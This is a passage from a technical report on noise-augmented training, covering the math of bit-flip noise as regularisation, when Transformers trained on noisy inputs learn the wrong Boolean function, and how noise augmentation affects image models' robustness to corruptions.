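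Streit and colleagues trained separate models for different insertion and deletion rates and used only simulated random sequences. Their results don't show how well a model trained at one rate works at another, or on errors from real DNA.

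## Why does training on noise work, and when does it teach the wrong function?

Training on noisy inputs discourages a network from relying heavily on any one bit. This helps when the input carries the same information in several places, as a codeword does. Without that redundancy, a flip can turn one valid input into another with a different right answer. A network trained only on noisy inputs will then tend to learn the best rule for those inputs, which may be wrong on clean ones.

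### Small noise as a penalty on steep functions

Adding a little random noise to the inputs has nearly the same effect as penalising steep functions, as Bishop showed in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (1995). A function is steep if its output changes a lot when the input changes slightly.

Take a network *f* with a single input *x* and a correct output *y*, and add noise ξ with mean zero and variance η². If the noise is small,

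*f*(*x* + ξ) ≈ *f*(*x*) + ξ*f*′(*x*) + ½ξ²*f*″(*x*),

where *f*′ is the slope and *f*″ the curvature. Putting this into the squared error and averaging over the noise gives

(*y* − *f*(*x*))² + η²*f*′(*x*)² − η²(*y* − *f*(*x*))*f*″(*x*).

The first term is the ordinary error and the second is a penalty on the slope. The third is close to zero by the end of training, because a flexible enough network then outputs the average correct answer for each input, so *y* − *f*(*x*) averages almost zero. With many inputs, the penalty is the sum of the squared slopes. An engineer could therefore train without noise and add the penalty to the loss.

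Bishop found a similar penalty for networks that output a probability and are trained with a loss based on its logarithm. This penalty divides each squared slope by *f*(1 − *f*), so the penalty for the same slope is about 25 times as large at an output of 0.99 as at 0.5.

### The exact penalty for flips

Flipping a bit changes the input too much for Bishop's approximation to hold. For a linear model, though, a short calculation gives the exact effect of flips at any rate.

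We write each bit as +1 or −1, and the model outputs the weighted sum *w*·*x* = *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ. The channel multiplies each bit by a random sign, which is −1 with probability *p* and +1 otherwise. This sign has a mean of 1 − 2*p*. Its square is always 1, so its variance is 1 − (1 − 2*p*)² = 4*p*(1 − *p*).

The expected squared error of a random output is the squared error of its mean plus its variance. The mean output is (1 − 2*p*)*w*·*x*, and the variances of independent flips add up. The expected loss is therefore

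(*y* − (1 − 2*p*)*w*·*x*)² + 4*p*(1 − *p*) Σ*w*ᵢ².

van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Marginalizing Corrupted Features*, give the general form of this result, which needs only the mean and variance of the corruption. It amounts to training on infinitely many corrupted copies of each example without having to create any.

The penalty favours many small weights over a few large ones. If the input holds three copies of a bit, a model can put a weight of 1 on one copy or 1/3 on each. Both fit clean data perfectly, but Σ*w*² is 1 for the first and 1/3 for the second, so training with flips pushes the model towards equal weights. The sign of an equally weighted sum is a majority vote, which is the standard way to decode a repetition code.

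The factor 1 − 2*p* shrinks the average output, so training enlarges the weights to compensate. Writing *v* for (1 − 2*p*)*w* turns the loss into

(*y* − *v*·*x*)² + λ Σ*v*ᵢ², with λ = 4*p*(1 − *p*)/(1 − 2*p*)².

This is ridge regression, a standard method that penalises large weights. If the receiver replaces each lost bit with 0, the same steps give λ = *q*/(1 − *q*) for an erasure rate *q*.

| Damage rate | λ for flips | λ for erasures |
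|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| 30% | 5.25 | 0.43 |

The enlarged weights also make the outputs larger on clean inputs. A model trained at a 10% flip rate gives outputs 1.25 times as large as ridge regression would. This doesn't matter if the answer is just the sign of the output, but it's an error if the output is supposed to be a quantity.

### When whole blocks flip

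Now suppose that errors invert whole blocks of bits, each block with probability *p*. All the bits in a block *B* share one random sign, so the block contributes a single random term, *w*_B·*x*_B, to the output. The penalty becomes

4*p*(1 − *p*) Σ(*w*_B·*x*_B)², summed over the blocks.

Training on bursts that corrupt whole blocks discourages the model from relying on any one block, however it divides the weight within that block. If the model's weights on nine copies of a bit sum to 1, the penalty from independent flips is smallest when each copy has a weight of 1/9. If bursts instead corrupt the copies in three blocks of three, spreading weight within a block doesn't reduce the penalty, so the model has to spread it across all three blocks.

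If a burst instead hits a block with probability *q* and then flips each bit in it with probability 1/2, the penalty is

*q*(1 − *q*) Σ(*w*_B·*x*_B)² + *q* Σ*w*ᵢ².

Training on such bursts therefore discourages reliance on single blocks as well as single bits, while training on scattered flips discourages only reliance on single bits. This may be one reason training on flips only partly protects against bursts.

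### Networks that create their own redundancy

Training on noisy inputs can only teach a network to use redundancy the inputs already contain, but training with errors inside the network can teach it to create redundancy. Judd and Munro (1992), in *Nets with Unreliable Hidden Nodes Learn Error-Correcting Codes*, trained small networks to report which one of several inputs was switched on. The signal passed through a hidden layer of units between input and output, and during training they reversed the sign of randomly chosen units in that layer. The weights before the hidden layer acted as an encoder and those after it as a decoder.

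With 16 inputs and 30 hidden units, the patterns for different inputs moved further apart as the failure rate rose, until the rate approached 50%. At failure rates above 25%, the smallest distance between two patterns was within the theoretical bounds for a 30-bit code with 16 codewords. Networks trained with more failures tolerated failures better in tests. Training converged faster with failure rates between 5% and 15% than with no failures.

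The codes also adapted to the inputs and the errors. Inputs that occurred more often got codes further from the others, which protected them better. In another test, Judd and Munro divided six hidden units into two groups of three and allowed at most one failure in each group. The network learned to store one bit in each group, repeated across all three units. This gave four patterns that could survive two failures, one in each group. If any two of the six units could fail, only two patterns could be protected.

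Decoding that code took an extra layer with two reliable units. One wrong unit in each group has to decode differently from two wrong units in the same group, and a single weighted sum can't always separate the two patterns. A network whose inputs have clustered errors may similarly need more layers than one that only has to handle independent flips.

### A function that noise erases

For any network that already fits its clean examples, rare flips add approximately

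*p* Σ(*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*⁽ⁱ⁾))²

to the squared error, where *x*⁽ⁱ⁾ is *x* with bit *i* flipped. The sum is the sensitivity of *f* at the input *x*, as Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, define it. If the outputs are 0 and 1, it counts the single flips that change the answer. Averaging over all inputs gives the sensitivity of the function. A function that copies one bit has a sensitivity of 1. Parity, which reports whether the number of 1s is even or odd, has a sensitivity of *n* on *n* bits, because every flip changes it.

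The penalty applies even where the right answer really does change. The AND of two bits is a small example. It equals 1 only if both bits are 1, so its value is 0 for three of the four possible inputs. Suppose all four are equally common, each bit flips with probability *p*, and the network receives 11. The original was also 11 only if neither bit flipped, which has a probability of (1 − *p*)². Answering 1 is the better guess only if

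(1 − *p*)² > 1/2, or *p* < 1 − 1/√2 ≈ 29.3%.

For any other received pair, 0 is always the better guess, so above a flip rate of 29.3%, the best rule for noisy inputs is to answer 0 every time.

At a flip rate of 30%, "always 0" is right on 75% of noisy inputs and AND is right on 74.5%. Although the difference is small, with enough training data a network that minimises its errors on noisy inputs will learn "always 0", which is wrong whenever the clean input is 11.

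With ten bits, an original of ten 1s arrives unchanged only if every bit is intact, which has probability (1 − *p*)¹⁰. The condition becomes (1 − *p*)¹⁰ > 1/2, so the threshold for *p* falls to 1 − 2^(−1/10), or about 6.7%.

The threshold also depends on how common each input is. If half of the two-bit examples are 11 and the other three inputs share the rest equally, AND remains the best rule at every flip rate below 50%. Rebalancing doesn't fix the ten-bit version. If half the examples are ten 1s and the flip rate is 10%, the best rule makes the opposite mistake and also answers 1 for any string with one or two 0s.

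### Which functions survive

*Self-Predicting Boolean Functions* (Weinberger and Shayevitz, 2018) studies functions whose value on a corrupted input is the best guess of their value on the clean input. It assumes that all inputs are equally likely and that bits flip independently. Every function of *n* bits then qualifies at flip rates below 1 − 2^(−1/*n*), because an input is more likely than not to arrive undamaged. No higher threshold works for every function, since OR, which is AND with the roles of 0 and 1 exchanged, fails above this one.

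For large *n*, the guaranteed rate is about 0.69/*n*. Only the bits that affect the answer count towards *n*, so padding a string with irrelevant bits doesn't lower the threshold. Once the flip rate exceeds about 1/*n*, almost no function of *n* bits is its own best predictor.

Parity is one exception. It is its own best predictor at every flip rate below 50%, and so is the majority vote of an odd number of bits. However, the evidence for parity becomes extremely weak as *n* grows. The parity of *n* noisy bits matches the parity of the originals with probability

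½ + ½(1 − 2*p*)ⁿ.

At a flip rate of 10%, the parity of four bits stays the same 70% of the time, but the parity of 20 bits does so only 50.6% of the time. With 20 bits, a network therefore needs a huge number of examples to learn that the parity predicts anything.

This probably added to the QR network's trouble with the check bytes. Each check bit is the parity of about half the data bits, so even if the network had learned all the padding, each check bit would still depend on about 62 bits from the header and a 14-character name. With 20 flips in the code, the parity of those 62 received bits would be right only about 51% of the time.

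Weinberger and Shayevitz also proved that applying the true function to noisy inputs makes at most twice as many errors as the best predictor for those inputs. A network that learns the true function therefore stays within that limit, but one that learns the best predictor for noisy inputs can be wrong on a large share of clean inputs.

### Transformers trained only on flipped inputs

In *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks can recover the true function from noisy inputs. They labelled random bit strings correctly and then flipped some of the bits. They trained the networks only on the flipped strings and ran the final test on clean ones.

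The Transformers did well on majorities of an odd number of bits. The team trained 300 Transformers and 300 LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, to find the majority of five particular bits in strings of 20 or 40, or of three in strings of 50. Each network had to learn which bits mattered from 2,000 noisy examples. At modest flip rates, the median Transformer did better than the best LSTM. On the parity of four bits out of 20, each Transformer either learned the function or failed completely, while the LSTMs almost never learned it from noisy inputs.

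But majority and parity are unusual because the best predictor from noisy inputs is the function itself. Peters and colleagues generated 3,200 random functions, each depending on at least five of ten input bits, and trained a Transformer on 5,000 noisy examples of each, at flip rates from 0 to 30%. The Transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy inputs, with little overfitting. On clean inputs, they succeeded only when the true function and the best predictor from noisy inputs had nearly the same sensitivity and nearly the same accuracy on noisy inputs.

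At flip rates below about 10%, the best noisy predictor was usually the true function. This fits the guaranteed thresholds of 12.9% for functions of five bits and 9.4% for functions of seven.

At higher rates, the best noisy predictor is usually less sensitive. A random function of *n* bits has an average sensitivity of *n*/2. For large *n*, Peters and colleagues calculate that its best noisy predictor has an average sensitivity of about

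(*n*/π) arccos(2*p*(1 − *p*)/(*p*² + (1 − *p*)²)).

This comes to 0.34*n* at a flip rate of 20% and 0.24*n* at 30%. They found no exceptions among several million random functions of five to eight bits, but they do give a six-bit exception.

### The trap

Transformers are also inherently biased towards insensitive functions. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra et al., 2022) found that Transformers with random weights compute functions of low sensitivity much more often than LSTMs do. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) proved that when a Transformer computes a highly sensitive function on long inputs, tiny changes to its weights tend to make it much less sensitive. This makes such weights hard to reach by training.

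Kövér and colleagues prove that a Transformer with random weights almost surely computes a function that has many inputs of low sensitivity. Parity has no such inputs, even when it depends on only a few of the bits, so they conclude that Transformers can't learn it on long enough inputs. The successes with 20-bit strings don't contradict this, because the theorem concerns what happens as inputs grow longer.

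The experiment with random functions can't separate this bias from ordinary loss minimisation. When the best noisy predictor is clearly more accurate on noisy inputs than the true function, any well-trained network should learn that predictor, with or without the bias. Peters and colleagues therefore looked for a function where the two are almost equally accurate but differ in sensitivity.

One experiment used a function of eight bits that equals 1 when exactly three or four of them are 1, and hid those bits among 14. At a flip rate of 20%, the best predictor for noisy inputs also outputs 1 when exactly two of the eight bits are 1. It is right on 62.4% of noisy inputs, compared with 62.0% for the true function, and its sensitivity is 2.6 instead of 3.5.

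Trained on 10,000 noisy examples, the Transformers moved towards the less sensitive function. The LSTMs failed too, but by memorising their training data. The team then added a term to the Transformers' loss,

−λ × sensitivity,

which rewards sensitive functions. With λ near 1, the Transformers learned the true function. The paper's abstract describes this term as a penalty on high sensitivity, but the experiment penalised low sensitivity.

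The term worked only for a narrow range of λ, and it didn't help when the true function was clearly less accurate on noisy inputs than another function. For example, one true function equals 1 when at least two of four bits are 1. At a flip rate of 32%, the best noisy predictor answers 1 unless all four bits are 0, and it is right on 70% of noisy inputs, compared with 68% for the true function. Few of the Transformers learned the true function at any value of λ. An engineer would also need clean examples to choose λ, and could train on those instead.

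### Correlated errors and clean examples

The experiments used independent flips on uniformly random strings. Peters and colleagues expect similar results if some bits flip more often than others, but not if the flips are strongly correlated. For example, if two neighbouring bits always flip together, a function that depends only on whether they agree keeps the same output at any flip rate, even though it is more sensitive than a function that copies one of the bits.

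The failures also needed high flip rates, at least for functions of a few bits. The 20-flip QR test flipped 3.35% of the bits, which is below the guaranteed threshold for any function of up to 20 bits. A function that depends on hundreds of bits could still change at that rate.

The most important restriction is that the networks never trained on a clean input. If a share *c* of the training inputs is clean and all strings are equally likely, a received string has the right label with a probability of at least *c*, whatever the function. So if at least half of the examples are clean, the true function is the best rule for the whole mixture at any flip rate.

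Often a smaller share of clean examples is enough. About 2% restores the right answer for the AND of two bits at a flip rate of 30%, and about 23% does for the AND of ten bits at a flip rate of 10%. At these shares the right answer becomes the better one in theory, so a real network would need more.

### Which tasks tolerate noise, and at what cost

The table shows how often the best noisy predictor is wrong on clean inputs when all inputs are equally likely.

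| True function | Flip rate | Best rule for noisy inputs | Clean inputs it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, or majority of an odd number of bits | Any below 50% | The true function | None |
| AND of two bits | 30% | Always 0 | 25% |
| AND of ten bits | 10% | Always 0 | 0.1% |
| At least two of four bits are 1 | 32% | At least one is 1 | 25% |
| Three or four of eight bits are 1 | 20% | Two, three or four are 1 | 11% |

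A network can have high average accuracy on clean inputs and still have learned the wrong function. For example, a network that always outputs 0 computes the AND of ten bits correctly on 99.9% of clean inputs, but it misses the only input where the answer is 1. Accuracy on noisy inputs is an even worse guide, because the Transformers that failed on random functions were nearly optimal by that measure. It is better to test on clean inputs and count errors separately for each correct answer.

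Error-correcting codes avoid the problem because their valid inputs are far apart. On a channel that flips 10% of bits, a string of seven random bits arrives intact only 48% of the time, and the receiver can't tell from the string whether it did. When a valid codeword of Hamming's seven-bit code arrives, there is about a 99% chance that it is the one the sender transmitted. If all messages are equally likely and the flip rate is below 50%, the best decoder for noisy codewords also decodes clean ones perfectly. A network that learns this decoder by training on noise therefore loses no accuracy on clean inputs.

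Transformers that receive the results of the parity checks match or nearly match maximum-likelihood decoding on several short error-correcting codes. Peters and colleagues suggest that Transformers are ill-suited to learning to decode such codes, but their experiments don't support that, because the inputs to their random functions had no redundancy and the final test used clean strings. A channel decoder has to work on noisy inputs, so it should learn the best predictor for those inputs.

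Reading uncoded text falls between these cases. If all messages were equally likely, the best prediction of each bit would be the bit received. Real messages aren't equally likely, so training on noise lowers clean accuracy mostly on rare ones, like the undamaged "drain" that became "grain".

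## Does noise augmentation make image models robust to other corruptions?

Noise augmentation makes image models much better at recognising noisy images and often helps with blur, but it can make them worse on fog and low contrast. Early experiments gave conflicting results on whether the benefit extends beyond the exact noise used in training. Differences in the amount of noise, the share of clean images and the tests used probably explain most of the conflict.

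Photographs suit noise augmentation because they are highly redundant. Noise can change every pixel in a picture of a dog without hiding the dog, so the correct label stays the same.

### How ImageNet-C measures robustness

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a network trained on and the data it receives in use. Corruption robustness concerns one kind of shift, low-level damage to the image. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defines corruption robustness as a network's accuracy averaged over a set of corruptions.

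Their test set, ImageNet-C, applies 15 corruptions to photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories of object:

- Noise: Gaussian noise, shot noise (caused by the random arrival of light) and impulse noise, which gives scattered pixels extreme values.
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness.
- Digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

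Each of the 15 corruptions has five levels of severity, which makes 75 damaged versions of every photograph. Impulse noise is the corruption closest to this report's main subject, since bit errors can cause it.

To score a network on one corruption, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up its error rates at the five severities and divide by the total for AlexNet, an early image network:

corruption error = (*E*₁ + *E*₂ + *E*₃ + *E*₄ + *E*₅) / (*A*₁ + *A*₂ + *A*₃ + *A*₄ + *A*₅).

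Here *E* is the network's error rate and *A* is AlexNet's. The average over all 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, or mCE, and lower is better. AlexNet scores 100 by definition. ResNet-50, which researchers still use for comparisons, scored 76.7. It made 45% fewer errors than AlexNet on clean photographs but only about 23% fewer on corrupted ones.

Researchers are supposed to train on other data and keep these corruptions for testing. Many later papers replace AlexNet in the formula with their own ordinary network, so mCE scores from different papers often can't be compared.

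### Two experiments that disagreed

Geirhos, Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained networks from scratch to sort images into 16 everyday categories, such as dog and chair. Networks trained on one distortion beat human observers on that distortion, but the improvement rarely carried over to other distortions.

Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, and uniform noise adds a random amount to every pixel. The two look similar to people, but a network trained on either one scored close to chance on the other. Networks trained on eight distortions at once got only 11% to 14% of images right when tested on the one kind of noise left out of training. Guessing would get 6%, and a network trained on the missing noise got more than 70%.

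Two years later, Rusak, Schott and colleagues reported nearly the opposite in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020). They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 already trained on clean photographs, adding Gaussian noise to half the images in each batch. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.5, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. The table gives accuracy after this and three other kinds of training.

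| Training | Clean images | All 15 corruptions | The 12 that aren't noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 39.2% | 42.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 75.9% | 49.4% | 47.1% |
| Learned noise | 76.0% | 51.1% | 47.7% |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 48.3% | 50.4% |

Speckle noise, which multiplies each pixel by a random factor, raised accuracy across all 15 corruptions to 46.4%. The learned noise came from a second network, which searched for the pixel noise that most confused the classifier. AugMix, an earlier method, blends several copies of an image after simple edits such as shifts and colour changes.

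These averages imply that Gaussian training raised accuracy on the three noise corruptions from about 27% to 59%. It raised accuracy on the other 12 by 4.8 percentage points, about one-seventh as much. Training on noise therefore helped with other corruptions, but AugMix did better on those. Rusak and colleagues chose the noise level by comparing scores on ImageNet-C itself, so their result may be slightly too high.

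### Noise strength and clean images

Rusak and colleagues point out that Geirhos and colleagues used far stronger noise. Geirhos's team also reduced the contrast of their images to 30% before adding uniform noise, which made the image content fainter relative to the noise.

Other results, however, suggest that training on one type of noise can improve accuracy on another. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and tested them on the same kinds of corruption. Training with Gaussian noise raised accuracy on impulse noise, which is much like salt-and-pepper noise, from 54% to 83%. Networks trained on all the corruptions except impulse noise reached 90% on it.

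How noise is added during training also matters. Yin and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, adding noise to every image with a standard deviation chosen at random between 0 and 0.4. Accuracy rose by an average of only 0.3 points on the nine non-noise corruptions they tested, compared with 4.8 points for Rusak and colleagues. The two sets of corruptions differ slightly, but two differences in training probably also contributed to the gap.

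Rusak and colleagues trained with a fixed noise level. When they drew the level from a range instead, accuracy on corruptions other than noise fell from 47.1% to 45.2%. They also kept half of the training images clean, which fits the finding by Wiemann and colleagues that alternating between clean and noisy images improved accuracy on both.

### What frequency explains

Yin and colleagues explain the uneven gains in terms of spatial frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the picture and carry its broad areas of light and colour, while high-frequency waves change from pixel to pixel and carry fine detail. In a photograph, most of the signal's strength is in the low frequencies, but Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies, so it obscures fine detail first.

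A network trained on noisy images learns to rely less on fine detail and more on broad areas of the image. This should help against blur, which removes fine detail, but hurt against fog and low contrast, which change the broad areas. The CIFAR-10 results mostly follow this pattern.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 93.7% | 96.9% |
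| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 78.3% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 76.2% |
| Motion blur | 80.8% | 77.2% | 84.9% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 94.6% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 95.3% |
| Average over all corruptions | 77.3% | 82.9% | 86.1% |

AutoAugment applies a mixture of image edits chosen to improve accuracy on clean images. Yin and colleagues removed its contrast and brightness edits to keep the test fair, and it still gave the best average robustness to corruptions.

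Training with Gaussian noise looks much less useful by mean corruption error (mCE) than by average accuracy. It raised average accuracy by more than five points but lowered the mCE only from 100 (the ordinary network's score) to 98. The mCE divides the error rate on each corruption by the ordinary network's error rate, which was low for fog. Noise training raised the fog error rate from 10% to 28%, which almost tripled the fog score and cancelled out large gains on other corruptions.

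The team also tested the explanation directly by adding single wave patterns to test images. The noise-trained network was much more robust than the ordinary one to high-frequency waves, but less robust to the lowest-frequency ones.

But training on noise with the same frequencies as a corruption doesn't always protect a network from that corruption. When Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency, accuracy on the heaviest fog fell from 74% to 46%. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because low frequencies carry so much of a photograph's content. The noise also lacked the coherent clouds that real fog forms.

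In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) found that frequency sensitivity also depends on the dataset, the training method and the network's design.

### What similarity explains

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, offer the broader explanation that training on a distortion helps with corruptions that resemble it, even if different formulas produce them. For example, a blend of shifted copies of an image looks much like motion blur, and training on such blends improves accuracy on motion-blurred images.

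They measured similarity with a network trained only on ordinary images:

1. Apply a distortion to a set of images and record the average change in the network's last hidden layer.
2. Do the same for the test corruption, averaging over many random examples of it.
3. Sample 100,000 distortions from the training scheme and find the one whose change is closest to the corruption's.

The distance in the last step is small if the training scheme even occasionally produces something like the corruption. This matches the result of a simple test, in which networks trained on a mix of impulse noise and motion blur had low error on impulse noise until its share of the mix was almost zero.

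Mintun and colleagues trained networks with 512 combinations of nine basic image edits. The rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions. The correlation was weak for brightness, perhaps because natural images already vary widely in brightness.

If similarity explains the gains, they should shrink on unfamiliar corruptions. To test this, the team built a second test set of ten corruptions, chosen to be as different from ImageNet-C as possible but about equally hard for an ordinary network. The table shows by how many percentage points each method reduced error.

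| Training | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on the unlike corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Patch Gaussian | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| Rusak and colleagues' learned noise | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian adds noise to part of an image, and DeepAugment distorts images by passing them through an image-processing network with randomly altered weights. The methods with more varied distortions kept more of their gains on the new corruptions. Networks that didn't rely mainly on augmentation did about equally well on both test sets, so the new corruptions weren't simply harder.

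This result supports both sides of the earlier disagreement. Training with Gaussian noise can help with many corruptions in ImageNet-C because several of them resemble noise to a network. One of these is glass blur, which shuffles nearby pixels. The benefit on a corruption chosen at random could still be small.

Similarity doesn't fully explain why Geirhos and colleagues found no transfer between two kinds of noise. A network might have represented the two very differently at such high strengths, but nobody seems to have measured the distance between them in that experiment. The distance measure is also imperfect. It put one new noise corruption far from impulse noise although the two are similar in design, and every augmentation method still helped with that corruption.

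### Impulsive training noise

Gaussian noise rarely produces extreme values, but faulty sensors and transmission errors often do. *Robustness Enhancement in Neural Networks with Alpha-Stable Training Noise* (Yuan, Li and Kuruoğlu, 2023) compares Gaussian training noise with α-stable noise, in which extreme values become more common as the parameter α falls from 2 towards 0. The noise is Gaussian at α = 2 and Cauchy at α = 1.

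| Training | CIFAR-10, all corruptions | CIFAR-10, impulse noise | MNIST, all corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 60.5% | 49.1% | 42.6% |
| Gaussian noise | 65.3% | 63.0% | 45.6% |
| Cauchy noise | 68.9% | 75.6% | 46.3% |
| Several values of α | 68.5% | 74.2% | 51.5% |

Cauchy noise beat Gaussian noise on both MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, and on CIFAR-10 it also helped more with blur. On MNIST, the mixture of several values was clearly the best.

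Yuan and colleagues clip pixel values outside the range from black to white, which probably explains part of Cauchy noise's advantage. Cauchy noise with a typical size of 0.1 pushes about 13% of mid-grey pixels to pure black or white, while Gaussian noise of the same typical size does so to fewer than one in 1,000. Clipped Cauchy noise is therefore much like mild noise on every pixel plus some salt-and-pepper noise. By Mintun and colleagues' reasoning, this mixture should help with more corruptions than either part alone.

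The networks were small, which limits how far the result applies. The MNIST network had only three units in each of its three layers. On a similar set of CIFAR-10 corruptions, Yin and colleagues' larger network scored 77% without noise training, compared with the 69% that Cauchy training achieved here. An engineer who expects bit errors has good reason to try impulsive noise, but the comparison needs repeating on a large model.

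### Damage to patches

The image counterpart of a burst error is damage to a patch of neighbouring pixels. Two training methods apply this kind of damage. Cutout replaces a random square with the average colour of the dataset, and Patch Gaussian adds Gaussian noise inside the square. *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (Lopes, Yin and colleagues, 2019) compared them on CIFAR-10. The mean corruption error (mCE) here uses the ordinary network as the baseline.

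| Training | Clean accuracy | mCE | mCE without noise corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2% | 100 | 100 |
| Cutout, 16-pixel square | 97.0% | 100 | 95 |
| Gaussian noise on the whole image | 94.1% | 89 | 100 |
| Patch Gaussian | 96.6% | 80 | 86 |

Adding noise to the whole image improved robustness but lowered clean accuracy, while Cutout improved clean accuracy but not robustness. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to only part of each image, improved both. Lopes and colleagues found that networks trained with it still use fine detail in their early layers without becoming too sensitive to it. This is probably because fine detail in the clean part of each image still reliably indicates the correct label.

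On ImageNet, Patch Gaussian lowered the mean corruption error (mCE) of a ResNet-50 by 13%, but by only 3% when the noise corruptions were excluded. Accuracy on clean images fell from 76.4% to 76.0% with the ResNet-50 and rose slightly with the larger ResNet-200.

The best patches were also much larger than a typical burst. On CIFAR-10 images, which are 32 pixels wide, they were squares about 25 pixels wide. A square can extend past the edge of the image, but it covers about 40% of the image on average. The method is therefore closer to whole-image noise with a clean region left over than to a local burst.

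None of the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C blocks out a patch, so these scores are weak evidence of how well patch training protects against patch damage. The closest test is in Mintun and colleagues' second set, where a checkerboard corruption hides regions of the image. Patch Gaussian lowered the error on this corruption only from 49.4% to 48.5%, while AutoAugment, whose shifts and rotations leave empty areas at the edges, lowered it to 43.8%.

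Rusak and colleagues found some evidence that it helps to match the shape of the training noise to the shape of the damage. Accuracy on images corrupted by snow improved when their learned noise could form patterns up to three pixels wide, instead of being chosen separately for each pixel.

### Damage to the image file

All these methods damage the picture after the computer has decoded it. Flips in the stored file can look quite different.

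In an uncompressed image, each colour value usually takes eight bits. Flipping the lowest bit changes the value by 1 out of 255, which nobody would notice, while flipping the highest changes it by 128. If each bit has a 1% chance of flipping, about 8% of values change, but only 1% have their highest bit flipped. This produces scattered noise with a few large changes, so training on impulsive noise is reasonable preparation for bit flips.

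A compressed file has much less redundancy, and its parts depend on each other. JPEG uses short strings of bits for common values and longer ones for rare values. Suppose A is stored as 0, B as 10 and C as 11, so that BAACA becomes 1000110. Flipping the first bit gives 0000110, which decodes as AAAACA. The flip has replaced B with AA and shifted every later letter by one place, which is the same problem an inserted bit causes.

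In a JPEG, the misplaced values describe blocks of eight by eight pixels. The file also stores each block's average brightness as a difference from the previous block's, so one mistake can make the rest of the picture too dark or too light. Some files contain restart markers, where the decoder can recover. A bit flip in the header can make the whole image unreadable.

The JPEG corruption in ImageNet-C compresses images so heavily that they lose detail, but it leaves the files intact, so it doesn't test robustness to bit flips or burst errors in compressed files. To prepare a network for such damage, an engineer could flip bits in the compressed training files, decode them and keep the original labels. Pixel noise would be a poor substitute because it never shifts or recolours whole regions, as damage to a compressed file can. An error-correcting code on the file would usually work better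 than either kind of training, since it can restore the exact bits before the decoder spreads the damage.

### From artificial corruptions to real photographs

Researchers also disagree about whether robustness to artificial corruptions carries over to natural shifts, meaning differences between sets of unaltered photographs. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet models and found little connection between the two kinds of robustness.

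They first had to separate robustness from general accuracy, because a better model usually does better on every test. They fitted a curve β that predicts an ordinary model's accuracy on the new images from its accuracy on the standard ones. A model's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats that prediction:

effective robustness = accuracy on the new images − β(accuracy on the standard images).

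One of the natural tests was ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs that other researchers collected by following ImageNet's original procedure. The correlation between effective robustness to artificial corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was only 0.24. Training on much larger datasets was the main thing that helped, but it didn't help consistently. At best, it reduced the accuracy lost on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 percentage points.

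*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) introduced new test sets in response, including ImageNet-R, which contains 30,000 renditions of ImageNet objects, such as paintings, toys and embroideries. The table gives error rates for a ResNet-50.

| Training | Ordinary photographs | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 63.9% |
| Speckle noise | 8.1% | 62.1% |
| AugMix | 7.1% | 58.9% |
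| DeepAugment | 7.5% | 57.8% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 8.0% | 53.2% |

Augmentation can therefore help with a natural shift, and Taori and colleagues agree that DeepAugment with AugMix has substantial effective robustness on ImageNet-R. But plain noise gained less than two points, so this is weak support for noise augmentation in particular. Hendrycks and colleagues also collected 1,000 blurry photographs and found that results on artificial blur tracked results on real blur. Error rates roughly doubled when a model trained on North American shopfronts had to classify French ones, and no augmentation method helped much.

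The two teams mostly tested different shifts. ImageNetV2 consists of normal, clear photographs, so there is little reason to expect training on noise to help there. Renditions change an object's texture, as does strong augmentation. Mintun and colleagues suggest that gains carry over when the network represents the artificial and natural changes similarly, which would explain both results.

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader et al., 2025) compared the effects of artificial corruptions and real bad weather on models that label every pixel of a street scene. All the models had trained on scenes in good conditions. The correlation between a model's average score on artificial corruptions and its score in real bad conditions was 0.76, but it varied greatly by type of corruption.

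| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

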